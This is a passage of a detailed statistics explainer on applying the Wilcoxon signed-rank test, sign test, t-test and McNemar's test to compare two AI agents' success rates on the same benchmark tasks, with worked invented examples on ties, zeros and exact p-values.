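# The Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two AI agents on the same tasks

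## What is being compared when two agents attempt the same tasks?

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, is a statistical test for paired measurements, meaning two readings on each of several subjects, one under each of two conditions. Researchers use it to judge whether readings are higher under one condition than the other by more than chance would explain. When evaluators compare two AI agents, the subjects are benchmark problems and the conditions are the agents. One agent has solved more of the problems, and the evaluator wants to know whether chance could explain the gap.

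### Agents, tasks and runs

An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act, which engineers call a harness or a scaffold. The harness gives the model its instructions, executes the commands the model writes, feeds back the output and ends the attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the thing under evaluation as "the harness and the model working together", and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) counts each pairing of a model with a scaffold as a separate agent.

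Two agents can share a model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 coding tasks under two configurations of the same harness. The first configuration let the transcript grow until it filled the model's context window of 20,480 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and then the run stopped. The second shortened old command output as the window filled and intervened when the model kept repeating itself. The first solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72.

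A task is one problem with a fixed starting state and a rule for deciding success, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks, each a real bug report or request from a Python project. An agent succeeds at a task if its change to the code makes the failing tests pass and doesn't break any that already passed. A run, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one attempt by one agent at one task.

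With one run per task, an agent's success rate is the fraction of tasks it passed. With several runs, the evaluator calculates the fraction of the agent's runs that passed on each task, called the task-level success rate, and then averages those rates over the benchmark. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which measures the effect of giving a coding agent a structural index of the codebase, has three runs per task, so every task-level success rate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Its signed-rank tests use these task-level rates.

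### Why the results come in pairs

Suppose agents A and B each make 20 runs on each of six tasks, with the following (invented) success rates.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Paired difference (B − A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |

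B leads by 0.15 on average, but the rates within each column vary far more than that, because task 1 is easy for both agents and task 6 is hard for both. If A and B had attempted different sets of six tasks, B might lead only because its set was easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to one candidate scoring 50% on this year's exam and another scoring 60% on last year's. The ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second candidate is better if both had taken the same exam.

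The gain is easy to put in numbers. The standard error of an average is roughly how far it would typically land from its long-run value if someone repeated the whole exercise. An analyst who treats the two columns as unrelated gets a standard error of 0.19 for the 0.15 gap, so the gap is smaller than its own uncertainty. An analyst who works from the last column gets 0.065. The formula behind this, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets it out for language models, is

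Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance term measures how far the two agents agree on which tasks are easy and which are hard. The unpaired analysis leaves that term out. In Miller's worked case, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, pairing cuts the variance by a third. In the table above the correlation is 0.90 and the cut is nearly 90%.

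In practice, evaluators should expect less than that, at least with a single run per task. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired variance is close to the variance of one model's score alone, or about half what the unpaired formula gives. For models that solve half the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest gap distinguishable from chance is 11 percentage points unpaired and 8 paired. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs on each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

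Pairing also preserves information that the totals lose. On the 110 tasks of *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents working in a game engine, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum setting solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 at its high setting failed, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude failed. They had the same result on the other 81. Claude's lead of 13 tasks would be the same if the split had been 13 to 0, which would be much stronger evidence of a difference, or 40 to 27, which would be weaker.

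### Null hypothesis, p-value and the two errors

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no difference. For the table, the null hypothesis is that on every task, A is as likely to pass as B. If that were true, the labels "A" and "B" would be arbitrary, and the difference on task 5 could as easily have been −0.35 as +0.35.

Each of the six differences can be positive or negative, which gives 64 sign patterns, all equally likely under this null hypothesis. Three of them put B ahead by 0.15 or more: the pattern in the table, the one where all six differences are positive, and the one where A wins only task 1. Reversing the signs in these three gives the patterns that put A ahead by 0.15 or more. So identical agents would produce a gap of at least 0.15 in either direction in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4% of the time.

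*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) defines the p-value as the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the agents are the same, because the calculation assumes that they are.

The significance level is the threshold that the researcher sets before looking at the data, usually 0.05. If the p-value is below it, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that there is a difference. The p-value for the table is 0.094, which is above 0.05, so the researcher does not reject the null hypothesis.

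The test can be wrong in two ways. A Type I error is declaring a difference when there is none. With six tasks and a 0.05 level, the test rejects only when all six differences point the same way. Identical agents produce that result in 2 of the 64 equally likely sign patterns, or about 3% of the time. A Type II error is missing a difference that exists, and power is the probability of detecting it. Suppose B is better and independently comes out ahead on each task with probability 0.8. The chance that it comes out ahead on all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or 0.26. The test would miss B's superiority about three times in four, so a failure to reject is only weak evidence in A's favour.

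The 0.05 level limits the Type I error rate for a single comparison. *GameEngineBench* compares 55 pairs of agent configurations, so if all the configurations were equally good, one would expect two or three false positives at that level. The paper therefore applies a correction that makes significance harder to reach. The 21-to-8 result has a p-value of 0.024 before the correction and 0.482 after it, and the paper counts it as a tie.

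### Chance in the tasks and chance in the runs

Some of the chance in the table comes from which tasks are in it. If the benchmark had more tasks like task 3, A would look better. The rest comes from variation between runs of the same agent on the same task. Agent A passed task 4 in 10 of 20 runs, and another 20 might well give 8 or 13 passes. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs by one agent on one task, with the model's random sampling switched off. The outputs first differed at the 94th token, and one run ended in a broken patch while the other ended in a working one. Differences like this add up to swings of several points in the score on a whole benchmark.

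The two kinds of chance can be large or small independently of each other. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from two question sets on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On one set, word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, but found some questions much harder than others. On the other, which tests whether an argument is logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models' answers to the same question were less consistent.

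Which kind of chance matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is whether B is better than A on these particular tasks, the tasks are fixed and only the runs are uncertain. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a list of specific open problems that someone wants solved. A company that tests each new agent on its own set of past support tickets is in a similar position if it cares only about those tickets. More often, the question is whether B is better on tasks of this kind. Then the six tasks represent a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and the choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the publication announced on the NIST page, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and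 accuracy across the population "generalized accuracy".

The table gives good evidence that B is better on these six tasks, but not enough to conclude that B is better on the wider set of tasks they might represent. If the six tasks are fixed, the scatter among the 20 runs gives the 0.15 gap a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap is three standard errors. The count of 64 patterns did not show this because it used one difference per task and ignored the number of runs. If the tasks are a sample, the standard error is the 0.065 found earlier, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors. With so few tasks, it would have to be about 2.6 standard errors to be significant at 0.05. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of real models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

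More runs per task reduce the random variation between runs, but only more tasks reduce the random variation that comes from which tasks were chosen. For the same reason, an evaluator should not treat 120 runs by each agent as 120 separate pairs. *AgentRewind* (2026), which compares agents on 82 tasks with the signed-rank test, averages the runs first and uses the task as the unit of analysis, because several runs of one task are not independent observations. The tasks themselves may still not be independent of one another.

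I think the population reading deserves some suspicion, because hardly any benchmark is a random draw from anything.

### Three meanings of "no difference"

The p-value of 0.094 came from one particular null hypothesis, and "the agents do not differ" can mean at least three things.

The strictest null hypothesis is that the agents behave identically on every task. It corresponds to the "sharp" null in randomized experiments, which says that the treatment has no effect on any unit, while the "weak" null says only that the average effect is zero. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) point out in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that in many settings some units will respond to a treatment even when the average effect is zero. Agent comparisons seem to be one of these settings. The harness rule that Lewis tested shortens old command output, which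 frees space on a long task but can also hide a detail the model needs, so it could plausibly raise the success rate on some tasks and lower it on others.

A looser null hypothesis is that the agents' mean success rates are equal. The agents may then differ on every task, as long as the gains and losses cancel out. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, treats this as the hypothesis of interest when researchers compare two search systems on the same queries. It is also normally the relevant hypothesis when people compare two leaderboard scores.

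The remaining hypothesis is that the typical paired difference is zero. "Typical" means the middle of the differences, for instance their median, which has as many differences above it as below.

Two made-up benchmarks of ten tasks each show that one of these null hypotheses can be true while another is false. On the first, B's success rate is 0.1 higher than A's on nine tasks and 0.9 lower on the tenth, so the means are equal but the typical difference is 0.1 in B's favour. On the second, the agents tie on eight tasks and B is ahead by 0.5 on the other two, so the typical difference is zero but B's mean is 0.1 higher. The agents don't behave identically on either benchmark, since identical behaviour would make the other two null hypotheses true as well.

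A firm that gives an agent a stream of jobs of roughly equal value should care about the mean. On the first of these benchmarks, it would finish no more jobs by switching to B, even though B is ahead nine times out of ten. Urbano notes that the signed-rank test is formally a test of the median because it works with ranks, and that reading it as a test of the mean requires the extra assumption that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre.

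## How does the signed-rank test turn task results into a p-value?

Wilcoxon turned measurements into ranks to save arithmetic. In 1945 the usual way to compare paired readings was the t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error, and someone had to square and sum the differences by hand. Wilcoxon was a physical chemist who led an insecticide and fungicide laboratory at the American Cyanamid Company and had a steady supply of small experiments to analyse. Bradley's biographical article *Wilcoxon, Frank* describes a statistical career spent on quick, easy methods, and Urbano also notes that Wilcoxon wanted simpler calculation. People now usually choose the test to guard against data that don't follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, but that was not his aim. He later conceded that such quick methods don't use all the information in the data.

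The test has since become a standard tool in machine learning. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended it for comparing two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, across many datasets. Each dataset supplies one pair of scores, as each task does when two agents are compared.

### From differences to rank sums

The procedure has four steps.

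1. On each task, subtract agent A's task-level success rate from agent B's.
2. Ignore the signs and rank the differences by size, giving rank 1 to the smallest.
3. Put the sign of each difference back on its rank.
4. Add up the positive ranks to get W+, and add up the negative ranks, without their minus signs, to get W−.

Step 2 works as written only if no difference is zero and no two differences have the same size. Agent results often don't meet these conditions, but the invented example below does. In it, each agent makes ten runs on each of eight tasks.

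| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Paired difference (B − A) | Rank of size | Signed rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 5 | +5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | 6 | +6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 3 | +3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 4 | +4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 | 7 | +7 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 8 | +8 |

B is ahead on seven tasks, and A's only win is the second-smallest difference, so W− = 2 and W+ = 34. For n tasks, the two sums always add up to n(n+1)/2, which is 36 for the eight tasks here. Software packages differ in which sum they report. R reports W+, while Python's SciPy library reports the smaller sum for a two-sided test, so one paper could give this result as 34 and another as 2.

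### The exact null distribution

To get a p-value, the analyst needs to know how often identical agents would produce rank sums this lopsided. As with the six-task table, the labels A and B are arbitrary under the null hypothesis, so the analyst keeps the eight sizes fixed and treats each sign as the flip of a fair coin. If the flips are also independent of one another, all 2^8 = 256 sign patterns are equally likely. (The fair coin is where the assumption of symmetry comes in.)

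Three of the 256 patterns have a W− of 2 or less:

- no negative differences, so W− = 0
- a negative sign on rank 1 only, so W− = 1
- a negative sign on rank 2 only, so W− = 2, which is the observed result

Reversing every sign in these patterns gives the three patterns in which A is ahead by as much. The two-sided p-value is therefore 6/256, or 0.023, so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

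The count for the six-task table used the mean difference, whereas this one uses ranks. A's only win in that table also had rank 2, so the signed-rank test gives the same p-value as before, 0.094. On the eight tasks, a sign-flip permutation test on the mean also matches the signed-rank test, because the differences there are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.8 in size and each rank is the size multiplied by ten. The two tests can disagree when the sizes are unevenly spaced.

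Listing all the patterns soon becomes impossible. Fifty tasks have about 10^15 of them. But W+ can take only 1,276 different values with fifty tasks, and a recursion gives the number of patterns behind each value. Write c(n, w) for the number of patterns of n signs in which the positive ranks add up to w. In any such pattern, the largest rank, n, is either negative, in which case the other n − 1 ranks must supply all of w, or positive, in which case they must supply w − n. So

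c(n, w) = c(n − 1, w) + c(n − 1, w − n)

For example, with four tasks, the positive ranks can sum to 4 in two ways. Either rank 4 is negative and ranks 1 and 3 are positive, or rank 4 is the only positive rank. A computer can count the combinations for one task and build up to fifty tasks almost instantly.

Because the number of sign patterns is finite, the p-value can take only certain values. With eight tasks, a W− of 3 gives a p-value of 10/256, or 0.039, and a W− of 4 gives 14/256, or 0.055. A test at the 0.05 level therefore has a true Type I error rate of 3.9%.

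### The normal approximation

For large samples, the exact count is impractical by hand. A normal curve can approximate the distribution of W+ instead, using only a mean and a variance.

Both follow from the coin flips. Rank i contributes i to W+ with probability 1/2 and contributes 0 otherwise, so its average contribution is i/2 and its variance is i²/4. Adding these up over ranks 1 to n gives

mean of W+ = n(n+1)/4

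variance of W+ = n(n+1)(2n+1)/24

which are the formulas in the R Project's *Distribution of the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Statistic*, the manual page for R's exact calculation. For eight tasks the mean is 18 and the variance is 51, so the standard deviation is 7.14. The observed W+ of 34 is 16 above the mean, or 2.24 standard deviations. A normal curve puts 2.5% of its area at least that far from the centre, so the approximate p-value is 0.025, against the exact 0.023.

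The normal approximation is close to the exact p-value even with 15 pairs. Wilcoxon's 1945 paper used the height differences between 15 pairs of corn plants, each with one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. The cross-fertilized plant was taller in 13 pairs, but the other two differences were large, with ranks 10 and 14, so W− = 24. In SciPy's documentation, the exact p-value for these data is 0.0413 and the approximate one is 0.0409. If there are no ties or zeros, SciPy by default uses the exact method for up to 50 differences and the normal approximation above that.

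With very few tasks, the normal approximation can change the conclusion. Suppose B is ahead on all five tasks of a benchmark. Then W+ is 15, its mean under the null hypothesis is 7.5 and its variance is 13.75, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.043. The exact p-value is 0.0625, the smallest that the exact two-sided test can give with five tasks. An analyst who overrides the default and uses the approximation would therefore report a difference as significant at the 0.05 level when the exact test would not.

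### Why five tasks are never enough

The p-value is smallest when every difference has the same sign. Only two of the 2^n possible sign patterns meet this condition, one for each agent, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2^n. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, explains this as the chance that n fair coins all come up heads or all come up tails. For five coins, that chance is 2/32, or 0.0625. With five untied tasks, the p-value therefore can't reach 0.05 however good B is, and the test's power at that level is zero. In Urbano's simulations, which drew 100,000 samples of five differences from each of four differently shaped distributions, the signed-rank test never rejected the null hypothesis.

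With six tasks, the test can reach significance at the two-sided 0.05 level, but B has to win every task. This table gives the largest value of the smaller rank sum that is still significant at that level.

| Tasks | Sign patterns | Smallest possible p | Largest smaller rank sum with p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 3 |
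| 9 | 512 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 8 |

The open textbook chapter *13.4 Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test*, from XYZ Homework, gives the same thresholds, with no critical value for five pairs and a critical value of zero for six. With eight tasks, B can lose one task and still be significantly ahead if that loss is among the three smallest differences. It can lose two only if they are the two smallest.

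Running each agent a thousand times on the same five tasks makes the differences very precise, but it doesn't remove this limit, because there are still only five signs to flip. A one-sided test, which counts only patterns that favour B, can reach 1/32, or 0.031, with five tasks. That test is legitimate only if the evaluator decided before seeing the results that a win for A would be of no interest, which is rarely true when people compare agents.

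The minimum number of tasks rises when the evaluator corrects for many comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 0.05 level by the number of comparisons. With 55 pairs of agent configurations, as in *GameEngineBench*, each comparison would need a p-value below 0.0009. Even if one agent wins every task, eleven tasks give a p-value of 2/2,048, or 0.00098, so each comparison needs at least twelve.

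### How big is the difference?

A p-value of 0.023 does not measure how much better B is. Two effect sizes suit the signed-rank test, and they measure different things.

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is the share of the total rank sum that favours B minus the share that favours A:

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

For the eight tasks this is 32/36, or 0.89. The correlation is +1 if B wins every task, −1 if A does, and 0 if the two rank sums are equal. *Non Parametric Effect Sizes*, an online guide with worked R code, describes it as a measure of dominance, which seems right, because it measures how consistently the ranks favour one agent and not how much the success rates differ. If every difference in the table were a tenth as large, so that B led by 4 percentage points on average instead of 40, the ranks, the correlation and the p-value would all be the same.

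The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is in the original units. In *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*, Hodges and Lehmann (1963) derived it from the test itself because they wanted an estimate that a few wildly wrong measurements could not ruin. To calculate it, the analyst averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of these averages. Eight differences give 36 averages. Here the middle two are 0.40 and 0.45, so the estimate is 0.425. The mean of the differences is 0.40 and their median is 0.45.

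W+ equals the number of these averages that are positive. For the eight tasks, 34 of the 36 are positive. The other two are −0.2 averaged with itself and −0.2 averaged with +0.1. Subtracting the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, 0.425, from every difference makes half of the averages negative and lowers W+ to 18, its mean under the null hypothesis. The estimate is therefore the lead that must be removed for the test to show no evidence in favour of either agent.

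The same list gives a confidence interval, the range of leads that the test would not reject. With eight tasks, the test rejects when the smaller rank sum is 3 or less, so the analyst drops the three smallest and three largest averages. The rest run from 0.10 to 0.70, and an interval built this way covers the true lead about 96% of the time if the differences are symmetric. I'd report this interval before the p-value because it shows how uncertain the lead is with only eight tasks.

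Adding 1 to the rank-biserial correlation and halving the result gives 0.94 for the eight tasks. This is 34/36, the share of the pairwise averages that are positive. The online guide uses the same conversion but describes the result as the chance that a randomly chosen difference is positive. That chance is 0.875, because 7 of the 8 differences are positive.

For a wider population of tasks, the Hodges–Lehmann method estimates the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two independently drawn differences. The pseudomedian equals the mean when the differences are distributed symmetrically, but otherwise the two may differ.

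### What the sign test and the t-test use instead

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so a loss on the task with the largest difference counts the same as a loss on the task with the smallest. For the eight tasks, the analyst counts the sign patterns with at most one negative sign. One pattern has none and eight have one, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 9/256, or 0.070.

The t-test uses the sizes of the differences themselves. The mean difference is 0.40 and its standard error is 0.116, so t = 3.43, and the p-value is 0.011 if the differences come from a normal distribution.

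The signed-rank test lies between the two because it uses the order of the differences by size but not how far apart those sizes are. Changing one result at a time in the eight-task table shows the effect. The last row is for Wilcoxon's corn plants.

| Data | Sign test | Signed-rank test | t-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight tasks as above | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| B passes all ten runs on task 8 (difference +1.0, was +0.8) | 0.070 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
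| B passes no runs on task 3 (difference −0.9, was −0.2) | 0.070 | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| 15 pairs of corn plants | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.050 |

B does better in the second row, yet the t-test's p-value goes up. The extra gain raises the mean difference from 0.40 to 0.425, but it raises the spread of the differences by a larger proportion. The signed-rank p-value stays the same because task 8 already had the top rank.

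In the third row, B fails completely on a task that A nearly always passes. The sign test's p-value does not change, since B still loses only one task. The signed-rank p-value rises from 0.023 to 0.195, because the loss moves from rank 2 to rank 8, which raises W− to 8. The rank-biserial correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.56, and the mean difference falls from 0.40 to 0.31, but the Hodges–Lehmann estimate stays at 0.425. Hodges and Lehmann wanted this resistance to extreme values, and it is appropriate if the −0.9 is a measurement error, such as one caused by a broken test environment. If B does fail that task every time, the estimate does not reflect a failure that a user would want to know about.

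The signed-rank test uses more of the data than the sign test, but it doesn't always give stronger evidence of a difference. In the corn plant data from Wilcoxon's paper, the cross-fertilized plants won 13 of 15 pairs, which is strong evidence if only direction counts. But the two pairs they lost were among the six largest differences, which weakens the evidence in both the signed-rank test and the t-test.

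## What happens when results are pass or fail and many tasks tie?

The worked examples so far avoided differences of zero and differences of equal size, but agent benchmarks routinely produce both. When each agent runs once per task and either passes or fails, every difference is zero or has a size of 1. In the *GameEngineBench* comparison of Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, 81 differences were zero and the other 29 had a size of 1. Those 29 differences all get the same rank, so the signed-rank test reduces to the simpler sign test.

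### One run per task

With one run per agent, the paired difference is +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. Write b for the number of tasks that only B solved, c for the number that only A solved, and m = b + c for the number of discordant tasks. After the analyst discards the zeros, m differences of the same size remain. Between them they would take up ranks 1 to m, and nothing separates them, so each gets the average rank, (m+1)/2. The rank sums are therefore

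W+ = b(m+1)/2 and W− = c(m+1)/2

Suppose that, on a 40-task benchmark, B alone solves 14 tasks, A alone solves 4, and they tie on the other 22. Then m is 18, every rank is 9.5, W+ is 133 and W− is 38.

Because all the ranks are equal, W− is c multiplied by a constant. Under the null hypothesis, each of the 18 signs is equally likely to be positive or negative. W− is 38 or less exactly when four or fewer signs are negative, which happens in 1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060 = 4,048 of the 262,144 sign patterns. Doubling this count to include the opposite case and dividing by 262,144 gives a p-value of 0.031.

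The sign test and the exact version of McNemar's test use the same calculation. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published his test in 1947 for comparing two proportions measured on the same subjects. It sets aside the subjects on which the two measurements agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would. Kotawala (2026) notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that randomly reversing the signs of the discordant results also leads to this calculation, so the sign-flip permutation test gives 0.031 too.

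The minimum of six tasks from the previous section applies to discordant tasks, where one agent passes and the other fails, so the exact test can't find a significant difference between two agents that differ on only five of 500 tasks.

### The tie correction

The normal approximation also simplifies. Each of the m ranks contributes a quarter of its square to the variance of W+, so the variance is m(m+1)²/16. Subtracting the mean, m(m+1)/4, from W+ leaves (b − c)(m+1)/4. Dividing that by the standard deviation, (m+1)√m/4, gives

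z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The square of this z is the textbook statistic for McNemar's test. In the example, z = 10/√18 ≈ 2.36, and the p-value is 0.018.

An analyst gets a different answer by applying the variance formula for untied ranks, m(m+1)(2m+1)/24. That formula adds up the squares of the ranks 1 to m, and the sum is larger than when all the ranks equal their average. The ratio of the two variances is

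2(2m+1) / 3(m+1)

which rises towards 4/3 as m grows, so the untied formula overstates the variance by up to a third. With 18 discordant tasks it gives 527 instead of 406. The z falls to 2.07 and the p-value rises to 0.039.

When only some of the differences tie, the correction subtracts (t³ − t)/48 from the untied variance for each group of t tied differences. When all 18 tie, the same formula subtracts 121, which reduces the variance from 527 to 406.

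### Exact, mid-p and approximate p-values

The 14-to-4 split now has several p-values.

| Method | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Exact McNemar's test (also the sign test and the exact signed-rank test) | 0.031 |
| McNemar's test with continuity correction | 0.034 |
| Mid-p | 0.019 |
| Normal approximation with tie correction | 0.018 |
| Normal approximation without tie correction | 0.039 |

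The continuity correction adjusts for using a continuous normal curve to approximate whole-number counts. It reduces the gap between b and c by 1 before dividing, so z is 9/√18.

The exact p-value adds the probability of the observed split to that of every more lopsided one. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, to offset the exact test's tendency to reject less often than its nominal level. With 18 discordant tasks, the exact test rejects at the 0.05 level if either agent wins four or fewer, which happens 3.1% of the time between identical agents. Rejecting at five or fewer would raise that to 9.6%, so no cut-off gives exactly 5%. The R package fuzzyRankTests handles this by reporting a range. For the 14-to-4 split, the range runs from 0.0075, the probability of a more lopsided result, to 0.031, the exact p-value, and mid-p is its midpoint.

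In return, mid-p no longer guarantees an error rate of at most 5%. If B wins all five discordant tasks, mid-p is 0.031, which counts as a significant difference at the 5% level. But when two identical agents have five discordant tasks, one of them wins all five 6.25% of the time. For some other numbers of discordant tasks the error rate is well below 5%, and over many comparisons it roughly evens out. Kotawala checked this by simulating pairs of equally accurate models on 500 questions, under five combinations of accuracy and correlation. The Type I error rates of exact McNemar's test, mid-p, the uncorrected and continuity-corrected approximations and a bootstrap (a test that resamples the questions) all stayed within 1.1 percentage points of 5%, though the exact and continuity-corrected tests had slightly less power.

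The choice between the exact calculation and the normal approximation rarely matters except near the 5% threshold. Kotawala found such a case on a public leaderboard, where gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The lead is about 46 questions, out of roughly 550 on which the models differ. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with the exact calculation, which is essentially the same evidence. The exact calculation is easier to defend because its false-positive rate at that threshold can't exceed 5% when the tasks are independent. For the 21-to-8 split in *GameEngineBench*, it gives the reported 0.024, while the tie-corrected approximation would have given 0.016.

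### Valid, but no better than McNemar's test

The signed-rank test is safe to use with one pass-or-fail run per task. Each difference is then +1, 0 or −1, so the mean difference is the probability of a +1 minus the probability of a −1. If the agents' success rates are equal, those two probabilities are equal, and the differences are symmetric around zero, as the test requires. With other kinds of scores, equal means do not guarantee symmetry.

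The signed-rank test has no advantage over McNemar's test on pass/fail results, and its effect sizes are misleading. If B alone passes 14 tasks and A alone passes 4, the rank-biserial correlation is (133 − 38)/171, or 0.56, which equals (14 − 4)/18. It stays at 0.56 whether the agents tie on 22 other tasks or 2,000, although B's lead in success rate falls from 25 percentage points to about 0.5. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is worse, because it is 1 if the analyst drops the 22 ties and 0.5 if they stay in, while B's actual lead is 0.25. A paper with one run per task should use McNemar's test and report the number of tasks only A passed, the number only B passed, the total number of tasks and the difference in success rates.

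The equivalence can fail with just two runs per task. Suppose that on two-thirds of tasks B passes one more run than A, a difference of +0.5, and on the other third A passes both runs and B passes neither, a difference of −1. The agents' success rates are equal, but the differences are not symmetric. The same can happen with partial credit, where a task's score can fall between 0 and 1.

### Ties with several runs

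With k runs per agent, every paired difference is a multiple of 1/k, so non-zero differences can have only k sizes. In *Code Isn't Memory* these are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Zeros also remain common. If two agents have the same chance of passing a task and the runs are independent, the probability that they pass the same number of runs is as follows.

| Runs per agent | Each passes half the time | Each passes nine times in ten |
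| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 5 | 25% | 46% |
| 10 | 18% | 31% |

If both agents always pass a task, or both always fail it, they tie on that task no matter how many runs there are. In one of *AgentRewind*'s comparisons, 47 of the 82 tasks tied.

Tied differences that aren't zero each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. If four differences have size 1/3, two have size 2/3 and one has size 1, the ranks are 2.5, 5.5 and 7. The analyst can still calculate an exact p-value by keeping these ranks fixed and flipping the signs. The recursion in the previous section still works if the analyst doubles the ranks to make them whole numbers and then, for each task in turn, subtracts that task's doubled rank where the original recursion subtracts n. This is essentially the shift algorithm that Streitberg and Röhmel published in the 1980s.

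Ties alone don't distort the false-positive rate. Urbano simulated differences that could take only a few values. In one setting there were 21 possible values, as when two search engines are compared by the number of relevant documents in their top ten results. Comparing two agents by their number of passes in ten runs per task gives the same 21 values. When the differences were symmetric, the signed-rank test falsely rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time with 50 or more queries.

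### Dropping the zeros or ranking them

Wilcoxon's 1945 paper gave no rule for zeros. He later recommended dropping them, and most textbooks and software adopted that advice. In 1959 the statistician John Pratt proposed ranking the zeros along with the other differences, then leaving the zeros' ranks out of both sums. The zeros get the lowest ranks, which raises the ranks of all the other differences.

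With one run per task, the two rules always give the same exact p-value, because the non-zero differences all share one rank whichever rule the analyst uses. With several runs they can disagree. Suppose each agent makes ten runs on ten tasks. (The results are invented.)

| Paired difference (B − A) | Signed rank, zeros dropped | Signed rank, zeros ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (two tasks) | none | none |
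| −0.1 | −1 | −3 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −4 |
| +0.3 | +3 | +5 |
| +0.4 | +4 | +6 |
| +0.5 | +5 | +7 |
| +0.6 | +6 | +8 |
| +0.7 | +7 | +9 |
| +0.8 | +8 | +10 |
| W− | 3 | 7 |
| Exact two-sided p | 0.039 | 0.055 |

The eight non-zero differences have 256 possible sign patterns. Under Wilcoxon's rule, which drops the zeros, five patterns have a W− of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/256, or 0.039. Under Pratt's rule, which includes the zeros in the ranking, seven patterns have a W− of 7 or less, so the p-value is 14/256, or 0.055. B's lead is significant at the 0.05 level only under Wilcoxon's rule.

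Both tests are valid because, under the null hypothesis, the signs of the tasks that didn't tie are coin flips whatever their ranks. The tests differ in how they weight large differences relative to small ones. Wilcoxon's rule gives the largest difference in the table eight times the weight of the smallest, while Pratt's gives it a little over three times the weight. As more tasks tie, Pratt's weights become more nearly equal, and the test gets closer to the sign test, which only counts wins. If five or more tasks had tied in this example, Pratt's p-value would have been 0.078, while Wilcoxon's would have stayed at 0.039. Adding tasks that every agent passes can therefore change Pratt's p-value but not Wilcoxon's.

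Despite that advantage, dropping the zeros can produce an anomaly, which led Pratt to object. Suppose each agent runs 20 times on each of twelve tasks. B is ahead on ten tasks, by 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55, and A is ahead on one, by 0.60. The p-value depends on the remaining task.

| Result on the twelfth task | p, zeros dropped | p, zeros ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B passes one more run than A | 0.034 | 0.034 |
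| Tie | 0.054 | 0.038 |
| B passes one run fewer than A | 0.042 | 0.042 |

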